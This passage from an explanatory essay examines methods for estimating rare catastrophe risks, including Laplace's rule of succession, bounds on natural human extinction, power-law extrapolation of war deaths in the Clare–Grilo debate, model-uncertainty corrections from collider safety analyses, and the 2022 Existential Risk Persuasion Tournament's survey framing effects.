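1. If an accident is impossible, a clean record is certain. If it is possible, the chance of 1,000 quiet trials, averaged over the uniform prior, is 1 in 1,001.
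2. Both hypotheses started at 50%, so the odds are now 1,001 to 1 in favour of "impossible". The probability that an accident is possible has fallen to 1 in 1,002.
3. If it is possible, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1 in 1,002 for the next trial. The overall chance is 1/1,002 × 1/1,002, or about 1 in a million.

The next table adds the chance of at least one accident in a further 1,001 trials.

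| Prior | Next trial | Next 1,001 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 in 1,002 | 50% |
| Log-uniform from one in a billion | 1 in 13,000 | 5% |
| Half "impossible", half uniform | 1 in 1,004,004 | 0.05% |

The rule-of-three bound of 1 in 333 exceeds the three estimates for the next trial by factors of about 3, 40 and 3,000.

The 50% in the top row holds for any number of trials. After *n* trials without an event, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of at least one event in the next *n* + 1, even if *n* is a billion. Harold Jeffreys objected that the rule's low confidence in a long run of uniform results "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's".

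Even a small probability on "impossible" has a large effect. If *q* is that probability, Wagenmakers and colleagues give the chance of the event on the next trial as:

(1 − *q*) / ((*n* + 2)(*nq* + 1))

After 1,000 quiet trials, a *q* of 1% gives about 1 in 11,000, and a *q* of 10% gives about 1 in 112,000.

### An even chance before the first trial

With *n* = 0, Laplace's rule gives a probability of one half. Tom Davidson objected to this in a 2021 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy about when developers might build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work). The rule implies that the first year of research had an even chance of producing such an AI. At the start of 1950, just after the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power, the rule would also have put the chance of nuclear war that year at one half. Anyone could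 have known beforehand that these figures were too high. The bias shrinks as years pass without the event, but it takes many such years to outweigh a prior this extreme.

Davidson's remedy is to choose the probability for the first trial from comparable cases. If that probability is 1 in *M*, and the analyst keeps one virtual success, the estimate after *n* trials without the event is 1/(*M* + *n*). Laplace's rule is the case where *M* is 2. For nuclear war, an analyst could base *M* on how often the two strongest powers of an era have fought an all-out war. If that suggested 1 in 50 a year, the estimate would start at 2% instead of Laplace's 50%.

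The full method has four inputs: the first-trial probability, the number of virtual successes, the start date and the definition of a trial. Users of Laplace's rule make the same four choices, but these are easy to overlook because the formula is so simple.

### Measuring the record in time

An earthquake can strike at any moment, so it is unclear what counts as a trial. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. A seismologist who treats the decade as one trial gets a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade. A colleague who treats it as ten yearly trials gets 48% from the same data, because the choice of trial length changes the prior. Before any observations, counting in decades implies a 50% chance of an earthquake within ten years, and counting in years implies 91%.

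Sevilla and Erdil solve this by dividing the quiet period into ever shorter trials. With *N* trials in the past decade, the chance that the next one is quiet as well is (*N* + 1)/(2*N* + 1), which approaches 50% as *N* grows. In general, after a quiet period of length *T*:

chance of no event during the next *t* = 1 / (1 + *t*/*T*)

The answer no longer depends on the unit of time, but the formula still assumes a virtual success. It amounts to a uniform prior over yearly rates from zero to infinity, so the forecast probability of disaster approaches 100% as the record gets shorter, whereas Laplace's rule starts at 50%. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using their formula when the record is much shorter than the forecast period, or when there is good reason to expect a long wait. The formula works better when there are events to count. Using the 14 most recent earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more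 in Chile, which go back to 1906, they get a 56% chance of another between mid-2022 and 2030. Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives 60%.

Now suppose that four years have passed without an AI catastrophe. The chance of one in the next year is:

- with yearly trials, 1 / (4 + 2) ≈ 17%
- with the time-invariant rule, 1 − 1 / (1 + 1/4) = 20%

Neither figure is credible, because four years are far too short a record to correct a bad prior. Even with a yearly risk of 50%, there would be a 1 in 16 chance of four years without the event. An analyst who started with a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 and used Davidson's formula would now estimate 1 in 1,004.

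The calculation also doesn't depend on what the catastrophe is. It gives the same 17% for an accident that kills a thousand people and for the extinction of humanity. If an analyst listed seven ways for AI to cause extinction, of which at most one could happen, the calculation would give each 17%, and the total would exceed 100%.

The start date is also disputable. Counting from the 1950s, when AI research began, gives about 1.4% with either rule. Measuring exposure by how much people use AI, instead of by calendar time, raises the estimate. If use doubled every year, the four quiet years would contain 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units of exposure and the next year 16, so the time-invariant rule would give 52%. The true risk may be higher than 17% or much lower, but estimating it requires knowledge of AI systems and how people use them.

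*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* criticises a rule of the same form by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, under which anything that has lasted *T* years has an even chance of lasting another *T*. Applied to people, the rule would give a ten-year-old a 50% chance of dying before 20 and a 90-year-old a 50% chance of reaching 180. The paper argues that real processes have characteristic time scales, which the prior should include.

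### 200,000 years of survival

Humanity's survival is a much longer record. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use it to put an upper bound on the risk of extinction from all natural causes combined, including unknown ones. If the yearly extinction rate is a constant *μ*, the chance of surviving for *t* years is *e* to the power −*μt*. They set the bound by finding rates so high that survival until now would have been very unlikely.

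| Start of the record | Yearly risk at which survival has a 1 in a million chance | Yearly risk at which survival has a 1 in 10 chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years ago, modern humans in Ethiopia | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 87,000 |
| 315,000 years ago, fossil from Morocco | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 137,000 |
| 2 million years ago, origin of the genus *Homo* | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 870,000 |

From the top row, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the yearly risk is "almost guaranteed" to be below 1 in 14,000 and "likely" to be below 1 in 87,000. They say "likely" because the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be 1 in 10 if the risk were 1 in 87,000. The probability that the risk exceeds 1 in 87,000 is a different quantity, and it depends on the prior. It is also 10% with a uniform prior over the rate, but about 0.6% with a log-uniform prior that starts at 1 in 100 million a year.

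Neither figure is a best estimate. Surviving 200,000 years is even more likely if the annual risk is 1 in 10 million than if it is 1 in 87,000, so the record sets an upper limit on the risk but no lower limit. For the same 200,000 years, the mean estimate of the annual risk is 1 in 200,000 with the uniform prior and about 1 in 1.1 million with the log-uniform prior.

Other species are a better guide to the natural extinction rate, though Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use them only to cross-check their bounds. The highest rate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year, and other estimates are several times lower. The median human-like species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record. Treating the bound of 1 in 14,000 a year as an estimate would give a 0.7% chance of natural extinction per century,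 40 times what even the highest mammal rate implies.

The high bound suits the paper's purpose, which is to compare natural risks with man-made ones. If man-made risks exceed the bound, they exceed the true natural risk too. The paper illustrates this with President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was between one in three and one in two. Supposing that 0.1% of nuclear wars would cause extinction, the risk for that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the bound. However, only the estimate of natural risk is conservative. Kennedy's odds and the 0.1% are guesses, and if they are too high, the man-made risk might not exceed the bound.

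### Survivorship bias

A long record of survival may give false comfort, because only survivors can study it. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, point out that observers must live on planets that have escaped destruction, however dangerous the universe is. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) likewise argues that the past record leads people to underestimate the risk. Tegmark and Bostrom avoid this bias by using the ages of planets. If planet-destroying disasters were common, few observers would live on a planet that formed as late as the Earth. They derive an upper limit of one such disaster per billion years, with 99.9% confidence.

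Humanity's survival so far may be misleading evidence about the risk of extinction, because our ancestors may have needed most of the 200,000 years to develop science. Anyone able to date the fossils would then find a long record, even if the risk had been high and our ancestors had just been lucky. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test this with four models of how long a species takes to become capable of such research.

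The bias is small in the simplest model, where the ability to do science arises through a single chance event that is equally likely in any year. Even if that event would normally take billions of years, the bound weakens only from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000. This is because, when the risk of extinction is high, the few species that develop science must do so quickly. If species typically died out within 1,000 years and science typically took a million, the exceptions would develop it after about 1,000 years, so their record of survival would be much shorter than ours. In two other models, one where the chance rises over time and one where several steps must occur in sequence, the bias stays moderate unless early success is almost impossible.

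The fourth model assumes that science takes a fixed time to develop, which can make the bias severe. If it always took exactly 195,000 years, only the last 5,000 years of survival would count as evidence, and the bound of 1 in 14,000 would weaken to about 1 in 360. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this model implausible because it does not allow for chance. They note that artwork and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe, so the timing was not fixed. This does not show how early science could have arisen. Extinction rates of other mammals are useful here because they depend much less on whether humans survived to measure them.

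### When "impossible" needs an argument

Low estimates also depend on the choice of prior and can be wrong. In the example with 1,000 quiet trials, the estimate of 1 in a million is a thousand times lower than Laplace's only because the analyst began by assigning a 50% probability to the event being impossible. Jeffreys used a similar prior, with extra probability on the event never happening and on it always happening. *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (2020) grants that Jeffreys's prior agrees with the intuition of experimental scientists, but calls its construction "ad hoc".

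The probability assigned to "impossible" therefore needs a justification from outside the record. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan, whom Wagenmakers and colleagues quote, based one on the laws of nature. If long experience supports the belief that a class of phenomena follows uniform laws, one new case can count for as much as many would without that belief. This argument can be made for the dangerous strangelets in the collider debate, which current theory rules out, but not for nuclear war or a large asteroid impact, which no law of nature forbids. Assigning 50% to "impossible" for either of these would be as arbitrary as Laplace's 50% for the first year, and would err toward underestimating the danger.

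A record without catastrophes is also much less useful when conditions change, because all these formulas assume that past and future trials carry the same risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues limit their bounds to dangers that have stayed constant or declined, which excludes nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. The record still helps a little with old dangers that modern life has made worse. Anyone who claims that a natural disease has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year would have to explain how modern conditions multiplied the danger at least 14-fold, or 870-fold if the lowest bound in the table is right.

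The National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022) records a workshop at which Alon Orlitsky, an engineering professor, argued that mathematics cannot predict a single yes-or-no event such as nuclear war. He said it can estimate the chance of unseen events when there are many possibilities to learn from, such as which cities terrorists will attack.

Gelman (2005) describes how he, Gary King and John Boscardin estimated the chance that one vote decides an American presidential election. Too few elections had been held to estimate this by counting such cases, and purely theoretical models gave unreasonable answers, so they combined a model with data on more common "precursor" events. An analyst of nuclear war could similarly start from the frequency of false alarms and crises, but would still need a prior for the chance that one of them leads to nuclear war, because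 none has.

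## Human extinction through war: extrapolating the record

No war has come close to killing everyone, but an analyst can estimate the risk by fitting a curve to the death tolls of past wars and extending it to a war that kills the whole population. Researchers using this method have obtained yearly risks from about 1 in 8,000 to less than 1 in 10 trillion. The estimates differ mostly because researchers choose different types of curve and fit them to different amounts of the data.

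### Extending a straight line

The method goes back to Lewis Fry Richardson, an English scientist who studied wars between states from 1820 to 1945. He claimed, as *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) recounts, that their sizes follow a power law, also called a Pareto distribution. Above some minimum size *m*, the chance that a war kills at least *x* people is then:

P(at least *x* deaths) = (*m*/*x*)ᵏ

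On a graph with logarithmic scales this is a straight line, and *k* is its steepness. The analyst chooses *m*, which determines how many wars count as the "tail", finds the *k* that best matches those wars, and reads the probability off the line at 8 billion deaths. Each tenfold increase in deaths divides the probability by 10 to the power *k*. A war with 8 billion deaths is 10 times less likely than one with 80 million if *k* is 0.5, but 10,000 times less likely if *k* is 2.

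The political scientist Bear Braumoeller offered a reason to expect this pattern. According to an article from the Mershon Center at Ohio State University, he argued that leaders hate to lose, so they make a series of decisions that each seem reasonable at the time but can lead to a catastrophic war nobody intended. Chance alone then determines whether a war stays small or becomes huge. This fits a power law, under which a war of any size has the same chance of growing tenfold.

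A power law cannot hold for wars of every size. Under a power law, a war with 800 million dead has the same chance of reaching 8 billion as a war with 8 billion dead has of reaching 80 billion, which is more people than there are. The probabilities must drop off faster or end at some death toll, but past wars were too small to show where.

### Terrorism: seven factors of ten beyond the data

There is far more data on terrorist attacks than on wars. Titotal uses a study of more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years, in which death tolls closely follow a power law, and extrapolates to an attack that kills everyone. He gets a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorist attack in the next 50 years, but advises readers not to take this figure very seriously. The trend is based on death tolls spanning three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation extends it by seven more. If the trend line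 curved down very slightly, the estimate would be at least 1,000 times lower.

The slope also changed during those 50 years, with the exponent ranging from about 1.5 to 3. By the convention such studies use, that corresponds to a *k* between 0.5 and 2. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people. Extrapolating from that death toll to 8 billion divides the probability by about 1,600 if *k* is 0.5 and by 7 trillion if *k* is 2.

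Estimates are uncertain even for events as large as the largest on record. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, estimated an 11 to 35% chance of at least one attack as large as 11 September between 1968 and the time of their study. The 11 September attack killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest, so they had almost nothing to compare it with.

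### From 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 16 trillion

In *How likely is World War III?*, Clare (2022) put the chance of an extinction-level war this century at about 1%. He started from Braumoeller's power law and combined the hypothesis that the risk of war has stayed constant (first row of the table) with the hypothesis that peace between the great powers has become more durable (second row).

| Hypothesis | Weight | Wars | Chance that a war causes extinction |
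|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 35% | One every 2 years | 0.06% |
| Durable peace | 65% | One every 5 years | 0.03% |

Clare favoured durable peace partly because the constant-risk model gives only a 21% chance of going this long without a major war. He also thought that nuclear deterrence had made great power war more damaging and that globalisation had made peace more profitable. In the second row, he halved the risk per war based on his own judgement, not a model.

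Braumoeller's line is very shallow. It gives a war a 1 in 200 chance of becoming at least twice as deadly as the Second World War, and a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion combatants. The second death toll is more than 200 times the first, but a war is only 17 times less likely to reach it.

Vasco Grilo, a contractor for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, objected that tails usually fall faster than a power law as events approach their maximum size. He ran his own analysis on the Correlates of War data, which cover combatants' deaths from fighting, disease and starvation from 1816 to 2014:

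1. He expressed each year's deaths as a share of the world population. Births continue during a long war, and the population grew during both world wars, so he considered this a better measure of extinction risk than total deaths per war.
2. He kept the deadliest 10% of years, about 20 in all.
3. He had software fit 111 types of distribution to those years.
4. He assumed that combatants make up half of all war deaths and calculated, for each curve, the chance of a year in which everyone dies.
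5. He took the median of the 100 best-fitting curves.

Grilo estimated the annual probability of human extinction through war at 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴, or 1 in 16 trillion. Clare's estimate is about 1 in 8,000 a year, roughly 2 billion times as high. Grilo presents his figure as a prior to be adjusted for weapons technology and other specific evidence, and says it could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude. For example, it would rise 14,000-fold if combatants made up only 10% of deaths.

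### How the curve and the tail decide the answer

Grilo repeated the exercise in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, using a catalogue of conflicts from 1400 to 2000 that includes civilian deaths. The next table gives the yearly risk of extinction from both datasets. The generalised Pareto is a version of the power law that can bend and even end at a maximum size. A zero means the curve ends before it reaches the whole population, or the result was too small for the software to distinguish from zero.

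| Curve fitted to the deadliest 10% of years | Wars, 1816–2014 | Conflicts, 1400–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto | 1 in 8,200 | 0 |
| Generalised Pareto | 0 | 1 in 2,900 |
| Median across curves | 1 in 16 trillion | 0 |
| Mean across curves | 1 in 760 | 1 in 170 |

In the newer data, the Pareto gives a risk close to Clare's and the generalised Pareto gives zero, while in the longer record the results are reversed. Goodness of fit hardly helps to choose between them. In the war data, the typical curve among the best 100 explained 99.7% of the variation, but Aaron Clauset, who advised Grilo on the analysis, warned that this measure is a poor indicator of how well a curve fits heavy-tailed data.

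Because the results varied so much, Grilo put more weight on a second test, in which he used only Pareto curves and changed how many of the 601 years he counted as part of the tail.

| Years included | Yearly risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| The deadliest 48% | About 1 in 8,000 |
| Those with deaths above 0.1% of the population, or 22% | About 1 in 100,000 |
| The 32 deadliest | 1 in 110 billion |

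He reproduced Clare's figure when he included nearly half the years, but his estimate of the risk was 14 million times lower when he included only the 32 deadliest. He argues that the most extreme years are the best guide to extinction and that 32 of them are enough for a reliable fit.

That sample is weaker than its size suggests. Across the 32 years, the share of the population killed ranges only from about 0.6% to 1%, and extinction would require 100 times the highest value. The highest values fall in the first half of the 17th century, during the Thirty Years' War, so many of the 32 probably come from one conflict. A long war can produce many years with similar death tolls, which makes the line steep but gives little information about the chance of a much larger war. The values also depend on a correction for missing records, which Grilo based on guesses by Peter Brecke, who compiled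 the catalogue and called his guesses not much better than wild guesses. For the Thirty Years' War, the correction multiplies recorded deaths by 11 or 12. Without it, the deadliest years are those of the two world wars.

Clauset raised a more general problem: the few largest events in any record fluctuate so much that data from a true power law can appear to bend downwards. Grilo replied that noisy data are a reason to rely more on prior knowledge, in this case that deaths cannot exceed the population. That limit requires the curve to end at 100%, but it does not explain the steep fall Grilo found between 0.1% and 1%.

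### Should one average the curves?

Ryan Greenblatt, another critic, objected to using the median. The curves are competing models of the same process, so at most one can be right. If the data cannot show which, the probability of extinction is the mean of their estimates, weighted by how likely each curve is to be right. For example, if 100 curves are equally likely, and 99 give an annual risk of zero while one gives 1 in 100, the annual risk is 1 in 10,000, but the median is zero.

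Grilo answered that a plain mean lets a single bad model determine the result. In his war data, the mean of the first 33 curves was about 1 in 9 trillion a year, and adding the 34th raised it to 1 in 155,000. He also pointed out that medians had combined forecasts better than means on the prediction platform Metaculus.

Greenblatt is right that the best estimate is a mean. Grilo's complaint is really about the weights given to the curves, and it is fair. Some of the curves fitted to the longer record deserve almost no weight, because they give a yearly risk of about 5%, which would have left humanity a 1 in 28 trillion chance of surviving from 1400 to 2000. But a risk of 1 in 8,000 a year would have given humanity a 93% chance of surviving the same period, so survival alone cannot rule out a figure like Clare's. Giving the Pareto curve a weight of 1% makes the total risk at least 1 in 820,000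 a year, 19 million times Grilo's median. To defend a figure near that median of 1 in 16 trillion, he would have to justify giving the Pareto curve practically no weight.

His best argument for a low weight is that the higher estimates make large wars far too likely to cause extinction. He calculates that for the yearly risk to reach 1 in 8,200, a war that kills a tenth of humanity in a year must have at least a 15% chance of killing everybody. Metaculus forecasters gave only a 5% chance that a nuclear catastrophe killing 10% of people would go on to kill 95%, which would still leave 400 million alive. Clare found this framing compelling and conceded that his own estimate might be about ten times too high.

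Clare doubted that past and future wars come from the same distribution, because globalisation and new weapons had made the Second World War far larger than earlier wars, and arsenals have changed again since. He thought extinction could not be a once-in-15-trillion-years event when the world had more than 12,000 nuclear warheads and a war was under way in Ukraine. Grilo replied that people could have said similar things in earlier periods, that the area nuclear powers could destroy in a first strike has fallen by 89% since 1962, and that the share of humanity killed in conflicts shows no clear trend over six centuries. The first-strike figure is relevant to nuclear war, but the six-century trend is less relevant because the record includes only one year in which anyone used nuclear weapons.

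Another commenter suggested applying the method to deaths from asteroids over the past 200 years. The method would give a minute probability of an impact that kills a billion people, regardless of what astronomers know about large asteroids. Grilo answered that deaths in the worst war years were within a factor of about 300 of extinction, while asteroid deaths have fallen short by a factor of at least 10 million. War data do require less extrapolation, but the comparison shows why evidence about the mechanism of a catastrophe can outweigh a record of small events.

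In *Great power war*, a later profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Clare puts the chance of a new great power war in roughly the next 30 years at one in three. He thinks such a war would probably cause fewer than a million casualties, and finds it "very difficult to say" whether it could threaten humanity's existence.

### Grilo's nuclear figure

For nuclear war, Grilo did model the mechanism. In *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?*, he multiplies three inputs:

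- a 1.31% chance per year that someone detonates a nuclear weapon in war, from a Metaculus forecast of 29% before 2050
- a 4.22% chance that the detonations leave the world with too little food, because soot from burning cities blocks sunlight
- a 1 in a million chance that such a shortage causes human extinction

The product is 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1.8 billion a year. He then takes the geometric mean of this figure and his prior for war (the square root of the two multiplied together), which gives 5.93 × 10⁻¹², or 1 in 170 billion. An arithmetic mean would have halved the modelled risk, but the geometric mean divides it by 93. The prior therefore has a large effect, even though it comes from a record that includes almost no nuclear war.

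The 4.22% comes from a simulation with a million samples, using forecasts of how many weapons would explode and two estimates of soot per unit of explosive power that differ by a factor of 68. The last input matters far more and has much less evidence to support it. Grilo derives it from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years. This gives the chance that an average mammal species goes extinct in an average year, so using it here assumes that a starving humanity would be in no greater danger.

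Grilo compares his input with a guess by the climate scientist Luke Oman, who put the chance of human extinction at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 if 150 million tonnes of soot reached the stratosphere. In Grilo's model, food shortages begin at 84 million tonnes, and he argues that the risk at that level would be considerably lower. Even so, the low end of Oman's range is ten times Grilo's input.

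### The chance that the argument is wrong

A more general objection, which applies to any very low figure, is the model uncertainty that arose with the RHIC bounds. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg account for it by splitting the full risk into two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument, the total probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Assessors of safety-critical software use the same kind of formula.

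Flawed arguments are common enough to matter. Journals retract only about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but a statistical model suggests that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Errors also occur when the stakes are high. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the reactions of lithium-7.

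The supernova argument for the safety of the RHIC collider took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the bound of 2 in a billion a year on the risk of disaster. After the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found an error in the safety case, which had ignored survivorship bias. Their corrected bound was below one in a trillion a year, lower than the original, which illustrates that a safety argument can be unsound without a disaster being likely.

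The worry about the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva was that it might create black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who co-wrote the main safety analysis, spoke in a talk of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support so low a figure for the overall risk. The written analysis is better because it avoids a single figure and relies on several arguments. Theory predicts that the black holes would decay at once. If they didn't, they probably couldn't shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have revealed the danger. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The chance that all these arguments fail is smaller than the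 chance that any particular one fails.

Ord and his colleagues also consider how unlikely disaster would have to be if the collider's safety argument were flawed. If society accepted 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, the probability of destroying a world of 6.5 billion people would have to stay below 1.5 in 10 million. With a 1 in 10,000 chance that the argument is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They say that few people have any idea what this chance is, and that assuming such a low value without a substantive argument would be too bold.

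The expected death toll depends on which prior is used to represent "no idea." A uniform prior from 0 to 1 has a mean of 50%, which would imply 325,000 expected deaths. A log-uniform prior from one in a trillion to one has a mean of 3.6% and implies about 24,000. Both exceed the limit, but only because they put substantial probability on high values. Physics gives reasons to put less probability there. Strangelets could destroy the Earth only if strange matter were more stable than ordinary matter, the collider produced negatively charged clumps of it, and these reacted readily enough to grow. A mistake in the cosmic-ray argument would not make any of those conditions true.

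Ord and his colleagues grant that, for ordinary probabilities, an error could just as easily mean the true risk is lower. But there is hardly any room below one in a billion, so almost any alternative value raises the total. They accept that their own argument might be wrong. Even if there were only a 10% chance that they were right to raise one in a billion to one in a million, the estimate would rise to about one in 10 million.

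### A 1% chance that Grilo's model fails

Suppose there is a 1% chance that Grilo's nuclear model is unsound, and that the yearly risk in that case is 1 in 100,000:

0.99 × 5.93 × 10⁻¹² + 0.01 × 0.00001 ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻⁷

The total is 1 in 10 million a year, nearly all of it from the chance that the model fails. Other guesses give very different results:

| Yearly risk if the model fails | Total yearly risk | Multiple of Grilo's figure |
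|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 17,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in a billion | 170 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 63 billion | 2.7 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 170 billion | 0.99 |

Grilo anticipates the objection and agrees that readers should distrust a model that gives a very low risk. He says that a model which put the chance of the 2009 global recession at one in a trillion would obviously have been wrong. But he argues that past economic trends would have shown that recessions happen, while past wars suggest that extinction by war is astronomically unlikely. He also thinks that unknown factors could lower the risk as easily as raise it, which cannot be right for a figure this close to zero. His reply to Clare is stronger. Both extrapolated from the record of war deaths, so a basic flaw in that method would also undermine Clare's estimate, and nobody should fall back on that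 estimate automatically.

A guess of 1 in 100,000 a year therefore needs its own justification. It matches the 1 in 1,000 chance per century that Toby Ord gives for existential catastrophe through nuclear war, a category wider than extinction. If the probability that someone uses a nuclear weapon in war is 1.31% a year, extinction would have to follow in about 1 in 1,300 cases. A guess of 1 in a billion a year implies that extinction follows in 1 in 13 million cases, and anyone who offers it has to explain how they can be so sure that people would survive.

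Oman's guess about soot, combined with Grilo's figures for nuclear use and food shortage, implies an intermediate risk of between 1 in 180 million and 1 in 18 million a year. This is probably too high, because Oman had a more severe case in mind. If there is a 1% chance that Oman is right and Grilo wrong, the total risk is 10 to 94 times Grilo's figure. A 1% weight suits a hidden mistake in a careful argument, but here both men guessed the disputed input. A reader who finds the two guesses equally credible should give each 50%, which puts the risk between 1 in 360 million and 1 in 36 million a year, or 470 to 4,700 times Grilo's figure.

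## Asking for percentages or odds: the 2022 existential-risk tournament

Oman and Grilo each had to guess the chance that a starving humanity would die out, and for many feared disasters nobody has anything better than a guess. Researchers can collect guesses from many people and report the median. The largest such exercise was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. In an accompanying survey, members of the public gave answers that differed by a factor of more than half a million, depending on how the institute asked the question.

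### How the tournament worked

The 169 participants were either superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts, or experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate change. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then joined mixed teams, and finally reviewed another team's arguments.

Paying people for accuracy is difficult when the answer will not be known until 2100. For the long-range questions, the institute rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers and gave prizes for explanations that teammates found useful. But the headline figures are the participants' own beliefs, which earned no reward, as the institute's research director explained in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

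The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 20% and 9%. For extinction caused by AI, they were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

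These experts were volunteers, and Karger does not claim that they represent their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and worry about AI is common in that movement. Experts also dropped out more often (51%, compared with 19% of superforecasters).

Debate changed few minds. In the first, private stage, the two groups' median estimates for extinction through AI were 6% and 0.5%. By the end, the ratio between the medians had fallen only from 12 to 8, although the gap had shrunk from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, which looks like substantial agreement when considered alone.

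### The same graduates, asked twice

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates recruited online. When it asked them for percentages, their medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. It then surveyed the same pool again, this time showing respondents eight or ten events with known probabilities, such as being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000), and asking them to fill in the X in "1 in X".

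| Median estimate by 2100 | Extinction through AI | Extinction from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% (1 in 260) | 1% (1 in 100) |
| Experts | 3% (1 in 33) | 6% (1 in 17) |
| Graduates, asked for a percentage | 2% (1 in 50) | 5% (1 in 20) |
| Graduates, asked for "1 in X" after examples | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 15 million |

The graduates' second estimate was 600,000 times lower than their first for AI and 750,000 times lower for all causes. With a world population of 8 billion, their first estimate of the extinction risk from AI, 2%, means 160 million expected deaths, while their second, 1 in 30 million, means about 270. An analyst who considered only extinction could justify almost any precaution against AI with the first estimate but very few with the second.

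The survey does not show which answer is closer to the truth. The lower one, 1 in 15 million, works out at about 1 in 1.2 billion a year over the 77 or so years to 2100. An average mammal species faces a natural risk of about 1 in a million a year. The graduates' answer therefore implies that humanity is more than 1,000 times as safe, even with war and AI included, and few respondents can have intended that. Humanity could be that much safer, since humans are more numerous and widespread than most mammals, but the claim would need an argument.

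The higher answer, 5%, equals about 1 in 1,500 a year. Humanity's long survival cannot rule out a risk that high, because the technologies people fear most are new. But the 5% estimate would need an argument too, and the graduates had no special knowledge to base one on.

Both answers are also medians, and a best estimate would need the mean. If even one graduate in a hundred had still answered 2% for AI in the second survey, the mean would have been at least 1 in 5,000, or 6,000 times the median.

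### Was it the odds or the examples?

The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the survey cannot show how much each contributed. The graduates were also answering for a second time, and some may have taken the new question as a hint that their first answers had been too high.

Commenters on the institute's announcement disagreed about the cause. One thought that the format would matter even without the examples, because people mostly use percentages for things like elections, where the chances lie between 5 and 95%, and odds for things like lotteries. Another expected the very unlikely examples to matter more, and proposed a test that separates the two:

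- One group would answer in percentages after seeing low-probability examples, such as a 0.0003% lifetime chance of dying from lightning.
- Another group would answer in odds after seeing mostly ordinary examples, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five and a 1 in 100 lifetime chance of dying in a car accident.

If the format is the main cause, the second group should give much lower estimates than the first. If the examples are the main cause, the first group's estimates should be lower.

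A follow-up by the institute suggests that the examples affect people's answers. When the institute removed the least likely examples from the list, several respondents chose the lowest probability that remained. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that these respondents might be badly miscalibrated, or might just mean that the risk is very low. If the second explanation is right, their answers only rank extinction below the listed events. An analyst who multiplied such an answer by 8 billion deaths would be using a number that the institute chose when it compiled the list.

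Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. Titotal thinks it is the best explanation for the gap, and cites an experiment in which people gave higher estimates of the number of African countries in the United Nations after a roulette wheel landed on a high number. He points out that anchoring could have affected both surveys. The lightning and lottery examples may have lowered the answers in the second survey, while the percentage scale may have kept those in the first above 1%, since people rarely write a figure like 0.00001%.

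### How ignorance becomes 5%

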